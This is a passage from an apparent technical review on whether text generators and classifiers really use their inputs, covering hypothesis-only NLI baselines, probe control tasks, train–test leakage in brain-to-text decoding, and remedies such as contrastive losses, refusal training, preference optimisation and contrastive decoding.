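The classifiers trained on hypotheses alone are the best-known prior-only baselines. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained them on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. These are some of the accuracies:

| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published model at the time |
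|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SPR, the best published model was given both the premise and the hypothesis, but it did worse than a model given only the hypothesis. Its 80.6% accuracy looks respectable only when compared with the 65.4% from always guessing the most common label. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is probably true whatever the premise.

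Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier that only considers words and pairs of adjacent words. They traced the clues it used to how people had written the data. Workers received a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict the caption, they often used "nobody", "sleeping" or "cat", the last probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. Text written by language models seems to show the same patterns more strongly. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses was 72% accurate on SNLI and 88% accurate on examples written by GPT-4.

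Gururangan and colleagues then tested full models on only the SNLI items that their classifier got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But as with B-Clean, a model that only repeated the classifier's answers would score zero on these items, so the 72.7% is as informative as the drop.

A low baseline score doesn't prove that the full model does better, so the difference between their scores matters more than either score alone. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples to fool existing models. On the second and third rounds, a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6% and 41.5%, and the same kind of model with both sentences scored 43.3% and 43.0%.

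### A baseline can fail on a dataset with an easy shortcut

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show what these baselines miss. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two together determine the label:

| Label | Code words |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
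| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs equally often with each label. In the extreme version, where the nine combinations are the whole dataset, a model therefore can't beat chance if it sees only one of the sentences, but it can be right every time if it sees both, even without understanding them.

Something similar happens in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The three nearest training examples also paired a camera with a crying child, and all three were contradictions. The noun is arguably weak evidence, since people do tend to smile at cameras, but this is not the kind of inference the dataset is supposed to test.

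Brain recordings could identify a sentence through cues unrelated to language. Suppose each reader gets the sentences in a personal random order and repeats that order in every session. The reader's identity or the position in the session gives no information about the sentence on its own, but together they identify it exactly. A recording may reveal both, because the fit of the electrodes differs between readers and the signal drifts during a session. These cues alone would produce a large likelihood gap.

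### Control tasks for probes

Researchers also train probes on an encoder's output to measure what reaches the decoder. But a flexible probe can learn a task itself, even when that output contains little information about it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe after assigning every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. Since the random labels are unrelated to language, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label.

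| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. When they compared ELMo's layers, the first had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

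*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks with random labels make an odd comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. A control has to match the shortcut that researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's chain of reasoning can restore a correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might just detect position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves this pattern, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

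### Test sentences that were in the training data

A large likelihood gap can also come from memory, if the model has trained on the test sentence with somebody else's recording. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, trained Wang and Ji's system on ZuCo with different ways of dividing the data. These are the BLEU-1 scores:

| New in the test set | After 50 rounds of training | After 80 rounds |
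|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 51.2 | 63.3 |
| Only the recordings, chosen at random | 53.8 | 65.4 |
| The sentences | 23.9 | 23.9 |

Testing on new people is less strict than it sounds because everyone in the dataset reads much the same sentences. Scores kept rising with more training only when the test sentences had also appeared in the training data. When both the people and the sentences were new, the system scored 24.5.

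UniCoRN, another brain-to-text system, decodes fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. A version whose encoder skipped its usual pretraining on brain signals scored 72.8 when the data were divided randomly between training and testing, and 25.9 when the test stories were new. With the random division, the pretrained version scored 50.2, though it was trained for less time. Yin and colleagues conclude that the decoder completes memorised passages from their first few words. The scores don't rule out that it recognised some passages from the recordings. Training on noise with the same random division would distinguish these explanations.

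The reported text leakage rate for ZuCo is 22.5% when only the people in the test set are new. This rate compares how many times people read a sentence in the test set and in the training set. It differs from the share of test sentences that also appear in the training set, which must be close to 100%.

More recent work mostly separates training and test text more strictly. Wang and colleagues put every text that recurs across ZuCo's tasks or releases into SemKey's training set and drew the test sentences from the rest. *EEGHyena2* uses the standard split, in which five of 984 sentences appear in more than one part. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes testing on new people by removing all of the test person's recordings from training. Unless the test sentences are removed too, they can remain in training through other people's recordings, and Yang and colleagues warn that holding out participants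 does not necessarily hold out text. *Brain-CLIPLM* also uses a collection of sentences to reconstruct its output. That collection needs to be checked for test sentences too, because a system can retrieve a test sentence that it never trained on.

### Copied output and varied output

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a model may copy training sentences. To detect this, researchers can search the training set for the sentence closest to each output, measured by shared word sequences or by distance between sentence vectors. Some matches are inevitable, since stock phrases like "He was elected to the" are common, so researchers need to compare against a baseline, the true test sentences. If outputs are much closer to the training set than the true sentences are, the model is copying. It may still copy the right kind of sentence for the input, so researchers also need to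 test whether outputs fit their own inputs.

An even simpler measure is the share of identical outputs. It exposed the version of Wang and Ji's system that wrote the same sentence for every input. But when a dozen people read each sentence, a perfect decoder would also output each sentence a dozen times. Repeated outputs are therefore expected for recordings of the same sentence, but they suggest that the decoder is ignoring its input when the recordings are of different sentences.

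Varied output is not evidence that a model uses its input. A program that printed a random training sentence for each recording would be fluent and vary about as much as real text does, but it would use no information from the brain. Even the BART model trained on noise produced varied biographies. If several people read the same sentence and a decoder generates a different biography from each person's recording, the variety is evidence against the decoder.

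### A minimum report for a new system

The checks below run from cheapest to most expensive.

| What to report | Cost | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Free-running scores | None beyond the usual test | The correct preceding words produced the score |
| Number of test texts that also occur in training, across people and sessions | A short script | The model had already learned the test texts |
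| Share of identical outputs, and the closest training sentence to each output | A short script | The model writes a stock text or copies old ones |
| Score of the best single fixed text | A short script | Any typical text would score as well |
| Scores against shuffled references, with a permutation test, also within each person, type of text and length | Rescoring | The outputs fit every reference equally well, or reveal only the person, type or length |
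| Scores with another item's input, everything else unchanged | One more generation run | The question, first word or other information did the work |
| Likelihood gap and free-running score against a model trained without the input | A second training run, preferably several | A model that knows only the label prior does as well |
| The same comparison with artificial signals that keep the timing | Further training runs | The model reads durations instead of content |
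| Results on new people with new texts | New recordings | The result depends on a quirk of one data collection |

The seventh row is close to the comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend for EEG, which replaces the brain signal with an uninformative input and keeps the generator and its other inputs fixed. Most of the EEG-to-text systems in the noise experiments would not have needed this comparison because they would have failed an earlier check. A developer whose model fails a quick check can fix the model before running the next check.

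A model that passes the test in every row could still be using a shortcut that nobody has thought of, like the code words. Feng and colleagues doubt that any list of tests could be complete, because a person who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules for solving the task.

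## What makes a generator use its input?

A developer whose model fails these checks can weaken the decoder, change the training objective or change the decoding method. The most direct evidence that a remedy works would be that the model's score drops more than before when items are tested without their own inputs, but few papers on these remedies report this comparison. Most report fewer hallucinations, which a model can also achieve by making fewer claims.

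### Weakening the decoder

*Word dropout* hides some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. Bowman and colleagues replaced a random share of them with a token for an unknown word, while the decoder still had to predict every word. In the earlier example of reviews and biographies, reading the input lowered the loss by 0.53 bits on the first word but only 0.21 on the second, when the decoder could see the first. If training hides the first word 75% of the time, the average reduction on the second is 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.53, or 0.45 bits. This is about twice the reduction without word dropout, even though the input is no more informative.

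Hiding preceding words from the decoder makes its text less fluent, because those words also carry grammatical information. Hiding all of them made the variational autoencoder use its code but sharply raised its loss, so hiding only some is a compromise. Bowman and colleagues hid 75% of the words in most of their later models, and *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) hid 30%.

*KL annealing* and *free bits* were devised for posterior collapse, where the loss itself penalizes the use of the code. KL annealing multiplies this penalty, the KL term, by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first there is no penalty, so the encoder can put information in the code and the decoder can learn to use it. In Bowman and colleagues' example, the KL term rose steeply early on, fell once the penalty took effect, and then slowly rose again. *Dynamic Canvas* increased the weight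 over the first 20,000 of a million training steps. Because the loss ends up as the original one, annealing can help a model that would otherwise get stuck during training, but it can't change which model has the lowest loss.

Free bits replaces the KL term with $\max(\lambda, \mathrm{KL})$, so a code of up to $\lambda$ bits is penalized no more than an empty one, but the decoder can still ignore the code. A large KL term shows that the code depends on the sentence. Showing that the decoder's predictions depend on the code requires swapping codes between sentences. Bowman and colleagues used the KL term as their measure.

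*Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) explains that too large a penalty makes the model ignore its input, while too small a penalty turns it into an ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs sentences but isn't suited to writing new ones. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), a constant penalty weight of 0.001 gave high BLEU scores for reconstruction, but models with better BLEU scores typically wrote worse sentences from random codes.

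A captioner trained with the standard loss has no KL penalty to relax, so only word dropout applies to it directly. Bachmann and Nagarajan used the same principle when they masked earlier nodes, which solved some of their path-finding tasks but failed on the larger ones.

### A loss that compares inputs

Instead of making the text harder to predict, a developer can train the model to tell the right input from wrong ones. Take a question $q$ with its answer $a$, the right image $v_0$ and $K-1$ wrong images. A contrastive loss compares how probable the answer is under each image:

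$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{p(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p(a \mid q, v_k)}.$$

Suppose the answer is "green", and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 with the right photograph and 0.1 with each of four others. The fraction is 0.8/1.2, and the loss is 0.58 bits. A model that ignores the image gives "green" the same probability all five times, so the fraction is 1/5 whatever that probability is, and the loss is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In general, a model that ignores its input has a loss of exactly $\log K$, even if it has learned the label prior perfectly.

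Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the image carries any information about the answer, no model that ignores the image can minimise the sum of this loss and the standard one. (Their version divides each probability by the probability of the answer with a blank image, but this factor is the same in every term, so it cancels.) They also show that $\log K$ minus the loss is at most the conditional mutual information. This bound assumes that the wrong images come from those that could accompany the same question. If the wrong images are easier to rule out, a model can lower its loss by recognising only the type of image. For example, if three of the five candidates come from other fields, recognising the field is enough to reduce the loss to 1 bit.

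The contrastive loss also can't replace the standard loss. A model that gives "green" a probability of 0.0008 with the right image and 0.0001 with the others has the same contrastive loss as the model above, although it would almost never write the word.

### TIDE

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the projector, the module that converts image features into input for the language model. It contrasts a vector for the question with vectors for five candidate images. This contrast never uses the answer, and it differs from the one in their theorem.

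The second stage trains small added weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions is paired with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model is trained to answer correctly when given the right image and to refuse otherwise, saying that the black image is blank or that the wrong image doesn't show what the question is about.

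The team applied the method to ten vision-language models, training some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. They tested each on 1,000 new questions, again with four images each, and counted how often the model treated a black or wrong image as if it were the right one. This mirage rate was between 45.0% and 88.2% for the original models and between 2.9% and 18.1% after training. People who checked a sample of replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B found that its rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8%.

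The trained models also refused more questions when given the right image. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, compared with 2.6% before training. The run with the lowest mirage rate (2.9%), which used InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer can adjust the balance between false refusals and mirages after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. For one Qwen run, this cut false refusals on a development set from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

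### What the second stage teaches

The contrast contributed little to these results. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen, Ahmed and colleagues trained the projector with only the loss from their theorem. The mirage rate fell from 75.9% to 71.8%, according to a text-only judge that overestimates both. Yet the training itself had worked, since the right image made the answer most probable for 93.8% of 64 questions from the training data, up from 75.0%.

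The mirage rate hardly moved for two reasons. First, the contrast doesn't train the model on what to write when no suitable image is present, and the term for the blank image cancels, so it has no effect on training. Second, the original model was already using its images. Its contrastive loss on those questions was 0.76 nats, well below the $\ln 5 = 1.61$ of a model that ignores them.

The contrast that TIDE does use made matters worse on its own, raising Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the preliminary study, the second stage alone did about as well as both stages together (9.7% against 9.4%). The decisive ingredient was the set of images in the second stage, as these results for one Qwen run show:

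| Training examples | Mirage, black image | Mirage, wrong image, same field | Mirage, wrong image, other field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

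Ordinary training on correct pairs raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also made the model answer almost any question about any image. Training on black images only taught it to recognise black images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't teach it to check the image either. But randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as those from the structured selection.

TIDE does better on a test with mismatched inputs than any other remedy here, though it was trained for that test. Some of the skill transfers to data outside its training. When Ahmed and colleagues left one field out of training, the mirage rate in that field averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark they had not trained on, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. As they blurred the correct images, the refusal rate of the model trained only with the second stage rose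 from 22.2% to 74.8%, so whether it answers depends on what is visible in the image.

This doesn't mean the model reads images better when it does answer. On HallusionBench, which pairs questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. Filtering the original Qwen's inputs with a separate program that matches images to questions also gave a mirage rate of 6.0%, with 25.8% false refusals. TIDE's advantage was that it answered more valid questions correctly than the filtered model (45.4% against 38.4%), but the unfiltered original answered 55.2% correctly.

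Refusal training also can't separate inputs that the model encodes almost identically. If a right and a wrong X-ray produce nearly the same vectors, the model must either answer both or refuse both. In the preliminary study, fields with more mirages on similar wrong images also tended to have more false refusals (rank correlation 0.82 over ten fields).

### Preference training without the image

Many developers train a model further on pairs of replies, one of which a person or another model preferred. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred reply $y_w$ more probable relative to the rejected reply $y_l$. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

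$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid v, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid v, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid v, q)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy restrains the model. The image $v$ is the same in both terms. If the preferred replies are usually more cautious or better written, the model can lower this loss by favouring such replies regardless of the image.

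*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a 96-question test for hallucination, so the images added nothing measurable to what the model learned from the preferences. This does not show that the model ignores images when it answers, which would require a test with swapped images.

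Their remedy adds a second comparison, which keeps the reply fixed and changes the image:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid v_w, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid v_l, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v_l, q)}\right).$$

The rejected image $v_l$ is a random crop that keeps less than a fifth of the original. If changing the image doesn't affect the probabilities that the model and its frozen copy assign to the reply, the difference is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, as in a contrast with $K = 2$. A third term stops the preferred reply from becoming less probable than it was at the start. Ordinary DPO allows this drop as long as the probability of the rejected reply falls further.

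On MMHalBench, where replies score from 0 to 6, Bunny scored 2.11 originally, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. Removing the image comparison from mDPO lowered the score to 2.36. About half of mDPO's gain over DPO comes from 12 questions that make a false claim about the image, where the average rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This is encouraging because recognising a false claim requires the image, but 12 questions is a small sample.

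A model could satisfy the image comparison by learning to recognise cropped images and making every reply less probable for them, without connecting the reply to what the image shows. Swapping images at test time would have ruled this out, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not do it. The loss also lacks DPO's usual justification. In the derivation of DPO, each reply's reward contains a term that depends on the image and the question, which cancels when two replies share an image but not when the images differ. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that the remainder shifts the comparison by an uncontrolled amount for each training example. This objection doesn't contradict the improved scores.

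### Fewer mistakes or fewer objects?

A newer method, *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), chooses the rejected image more carefully. It makes 30 copies of the image, each with a random 9% masked, and keeps the copy that an image encoder rates as least like the original, assuming that this mask hides something important. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions that mention an absent object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. Completely black images worked almost as well as the chosen masks on MMHalBench (2.90 against 3.03), so the model may not have needed to learn much about the masked details.

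The trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, with its coverage on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, falling from 51.0% to 46.7%. Feng, Wu and colleagues argue that less informative replies don't explain their gains, because their model's recall is similar to that of an earlier preference-trained model. But if preference training generally makes models say less, the right comparison is with the original model.

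In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) made that comparison for four other preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original model's captions mentioned 80.5% of the objects present, while the trained versions' captions mentioned 65.1% to 76.2%. Lee then made the original model stop earlier, by raising the score of the token that ends a caption, until it mentioned as many real objects as each trained version. For three of the four versions, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the fall in hallucinations. The fourth showed no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early.

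Some of the improvement survived the adjustment. RLAIF-V, the best of the four, had cut the share of wrong object mentions by 11.0 percentage points, and 4.3 of those points remained. It was also the only one with a large image-dependent preference for objects that were really there. Lee did not test mDPO. On LLaVA, hallucinations fell with mDPO even though its coverage on AMBER was slightly higher than the original model's (52.4% against 51.8%), so saying less can't explain the drop. On Bunny, coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, so saying less could be the explanation.

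Making the trained models write longer captions didn't bring back the missing objects, and the models mostly repeated objects they had already named. Lee recovered many of the missing objects by adding ones that the original model had named with high confidence, though more than half of the additions were wrong. This is one of the few remedies that has been checked by swapping the image. The confidence scores ranked a correct addition above a wrong one 68% to 69% of the time with the right image, compared with 52% to 54% with another image (chance is 50%).

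Other preference experiments show that training can easily shift a model between its inputs without improving its use of them. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) took a model that predicts cognitive decline and trained it to avoid unsupported references to brain scans, by rejecting replies with such language. On a separate group of patients, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.153 to 0.459 with text alone but fell from 0.723 to 0.477 with all inputs. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave a model a written passage and a picture of another passage that contradicted it. Preference training against misleading pictures reduced the model's reliance on the picture when the two were presented in one order, and increased its reliance on the text when they were presented in the other.

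Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve the problem either if the model can work them out from the questions alone. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) examined a model after reinforcement learning on visual reasoning. The model averaged 62.0 on six benchmarks with the real images and 59.8 with plain black or white ones.

### Subtracting the prior

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it chooses its text. Ordinary decoding looks for a text $y$ with a high $\log p(y \mid x)$, which favours texts that are probable for any input. To counter this, the developer can add a multiple of how much the input raised the text's probability:

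$$S(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \alpha\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)\big].$$

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, and $\log p(x)$ is the same for every candidate. The rule therefore favours captions from which somebody could guess the photograph. These are three candidates for the photograph of the empty green bus, with $\alpha = 1$ and made-up probabilities in bits:

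| Caption | $\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ | $\log_2 p(y)$ | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street in a small town. | −6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| An empty green bus stands at the station. | −7 | −12 | +5 | −2 |
| A red bus waits outside the town hall. | −8 | −5 | −3 | −11 |

Ordinary decoding picks the first caption, which fits every photograph of the town. With any $\alpha$ above 0.2, the rule picks the second caption. The third drops further behind because the photograph makes it less probable than usual.

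The same rule can give nonsense a high score. Suppose "Station green bus bus" has a log-probability of −20 with the photograph and −40 without it. Its score is 0, the best of all. Developers therefore usually add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token much less probable than the most probable one, for example less than a tenth as probable.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) introduced a version of this rule for dialogue in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, because chatbots kept replying "I don't know". Subtracting the prior from the whole reply could make it ungrammatical, so they subtracted it only for the first few words. In another version, they generated a list of replies without the subtraction, then reranked them using a second model that predicts the message from the reply, the $p(x \mid y)$ in Bayes' rule. *Context-aware decoding*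 (2023) applies the subtraction at each token when a language model answers from a document. It compares the model's predictions with and without the document, to keep the model from relying on what it learned in training.

*Visual contrastive decoding* does the same for images, but subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy copy of the image instead of a true prior. With scores $z$ for each token and a noisy image $v^*$, the new score is

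$$(1+\alpha)\,z(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,z(y_t \mid v^*, q, y_{<t}).$$

### Where the gains came from

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the subtraction from the plausibility constraint that comes with it. They had three models caption 500 photographs, and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

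| How the model chose tokens | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Always the most probable token | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The constraint alone did better than the full method on all three models, so the subtraction seems to have hurt. The constraint helped by moving the output closer to what the model would write by always taking the most probable token. Always taking that token needs no extra computation and did best. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size on LLaVA, the rate was 51.4%, also lower than with the full method.

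Results on yes/no questions about whether an object is present support the same conclusion. Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to the score for every question, regardless of the image, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, higher than ordinary decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods tested. The best constant was chosen using the same questions, which inflates its accuracy, but a method that responds to the image should still have done better.

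*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) called the method's reported gains on this benchmark misleading. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), the method scored below ordinary decoding on LLaVA-1.5 (84.37% against 85.17%) and Shikra (74.13% against 77.21%).

The noisy copy may be the main problem, since it approximates the label prior poorly. Bendre and colleagues could still use the model's activations on the noisy image to tell, with fair accuracy, whether an object was present. Much of that information cancels in the subtraction. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also found that noise sometimes fails to provoke a hallucination, so subtracting the resulting prediction can lower the probability of the right answer. These results don't rule out the general method of subtracting the predictions of a model without the input, but they show that a decoding method needs the same controls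 as a new model, including one that replaces its correction with noise.

### When the prior is right

*Content-free calibration*, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), corrects a language model's bias towards certain answers. The user replaces the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. For real inputs, the user then divides each answer's probability by its recorded value. This makes sense when the bias comes from the prompt, for instance because its last example happened to be positive.

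Dividing by the prior can cause errors when the prior matches real frequencies. For the bus at dusk, the correct probabilities were 88% for red and 12% for green, while the town's buses are 90% red and 10% green. Dividing gives 0.98 for red and 1.2 for green, so the calibrated captioner writes "green" and is wrong 88% of the time. The milder rule with $\alpha = 1$ still chooses "red" because it also counts how probable the caption is. The right $\alpha$ depends on whether the developer wants the most probable text or the text most informative about the input.

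None of these rules can recover information that the encoder never extracted. If two recordings produce the same vectors, each sentence has the same probability given either recording, so any score computed from those probabilities is also the same. If the model ignores its input entirely, $p(y \mid x)$ equals $p(y)$, the bracket is zero for every sentence, and changing $\alpha$ has no effect.

If the input changes the output only in arbitrary ways, the subtraction amplifies those changes. Wang and Ji's system wrote different biographies for different sets of random numbers, and a larger $\alpha$ would probably have made the biographies more distinctive without making them more accurate. Such a system needs an encoder that extracts more information from the recordings, or more informative recordings.
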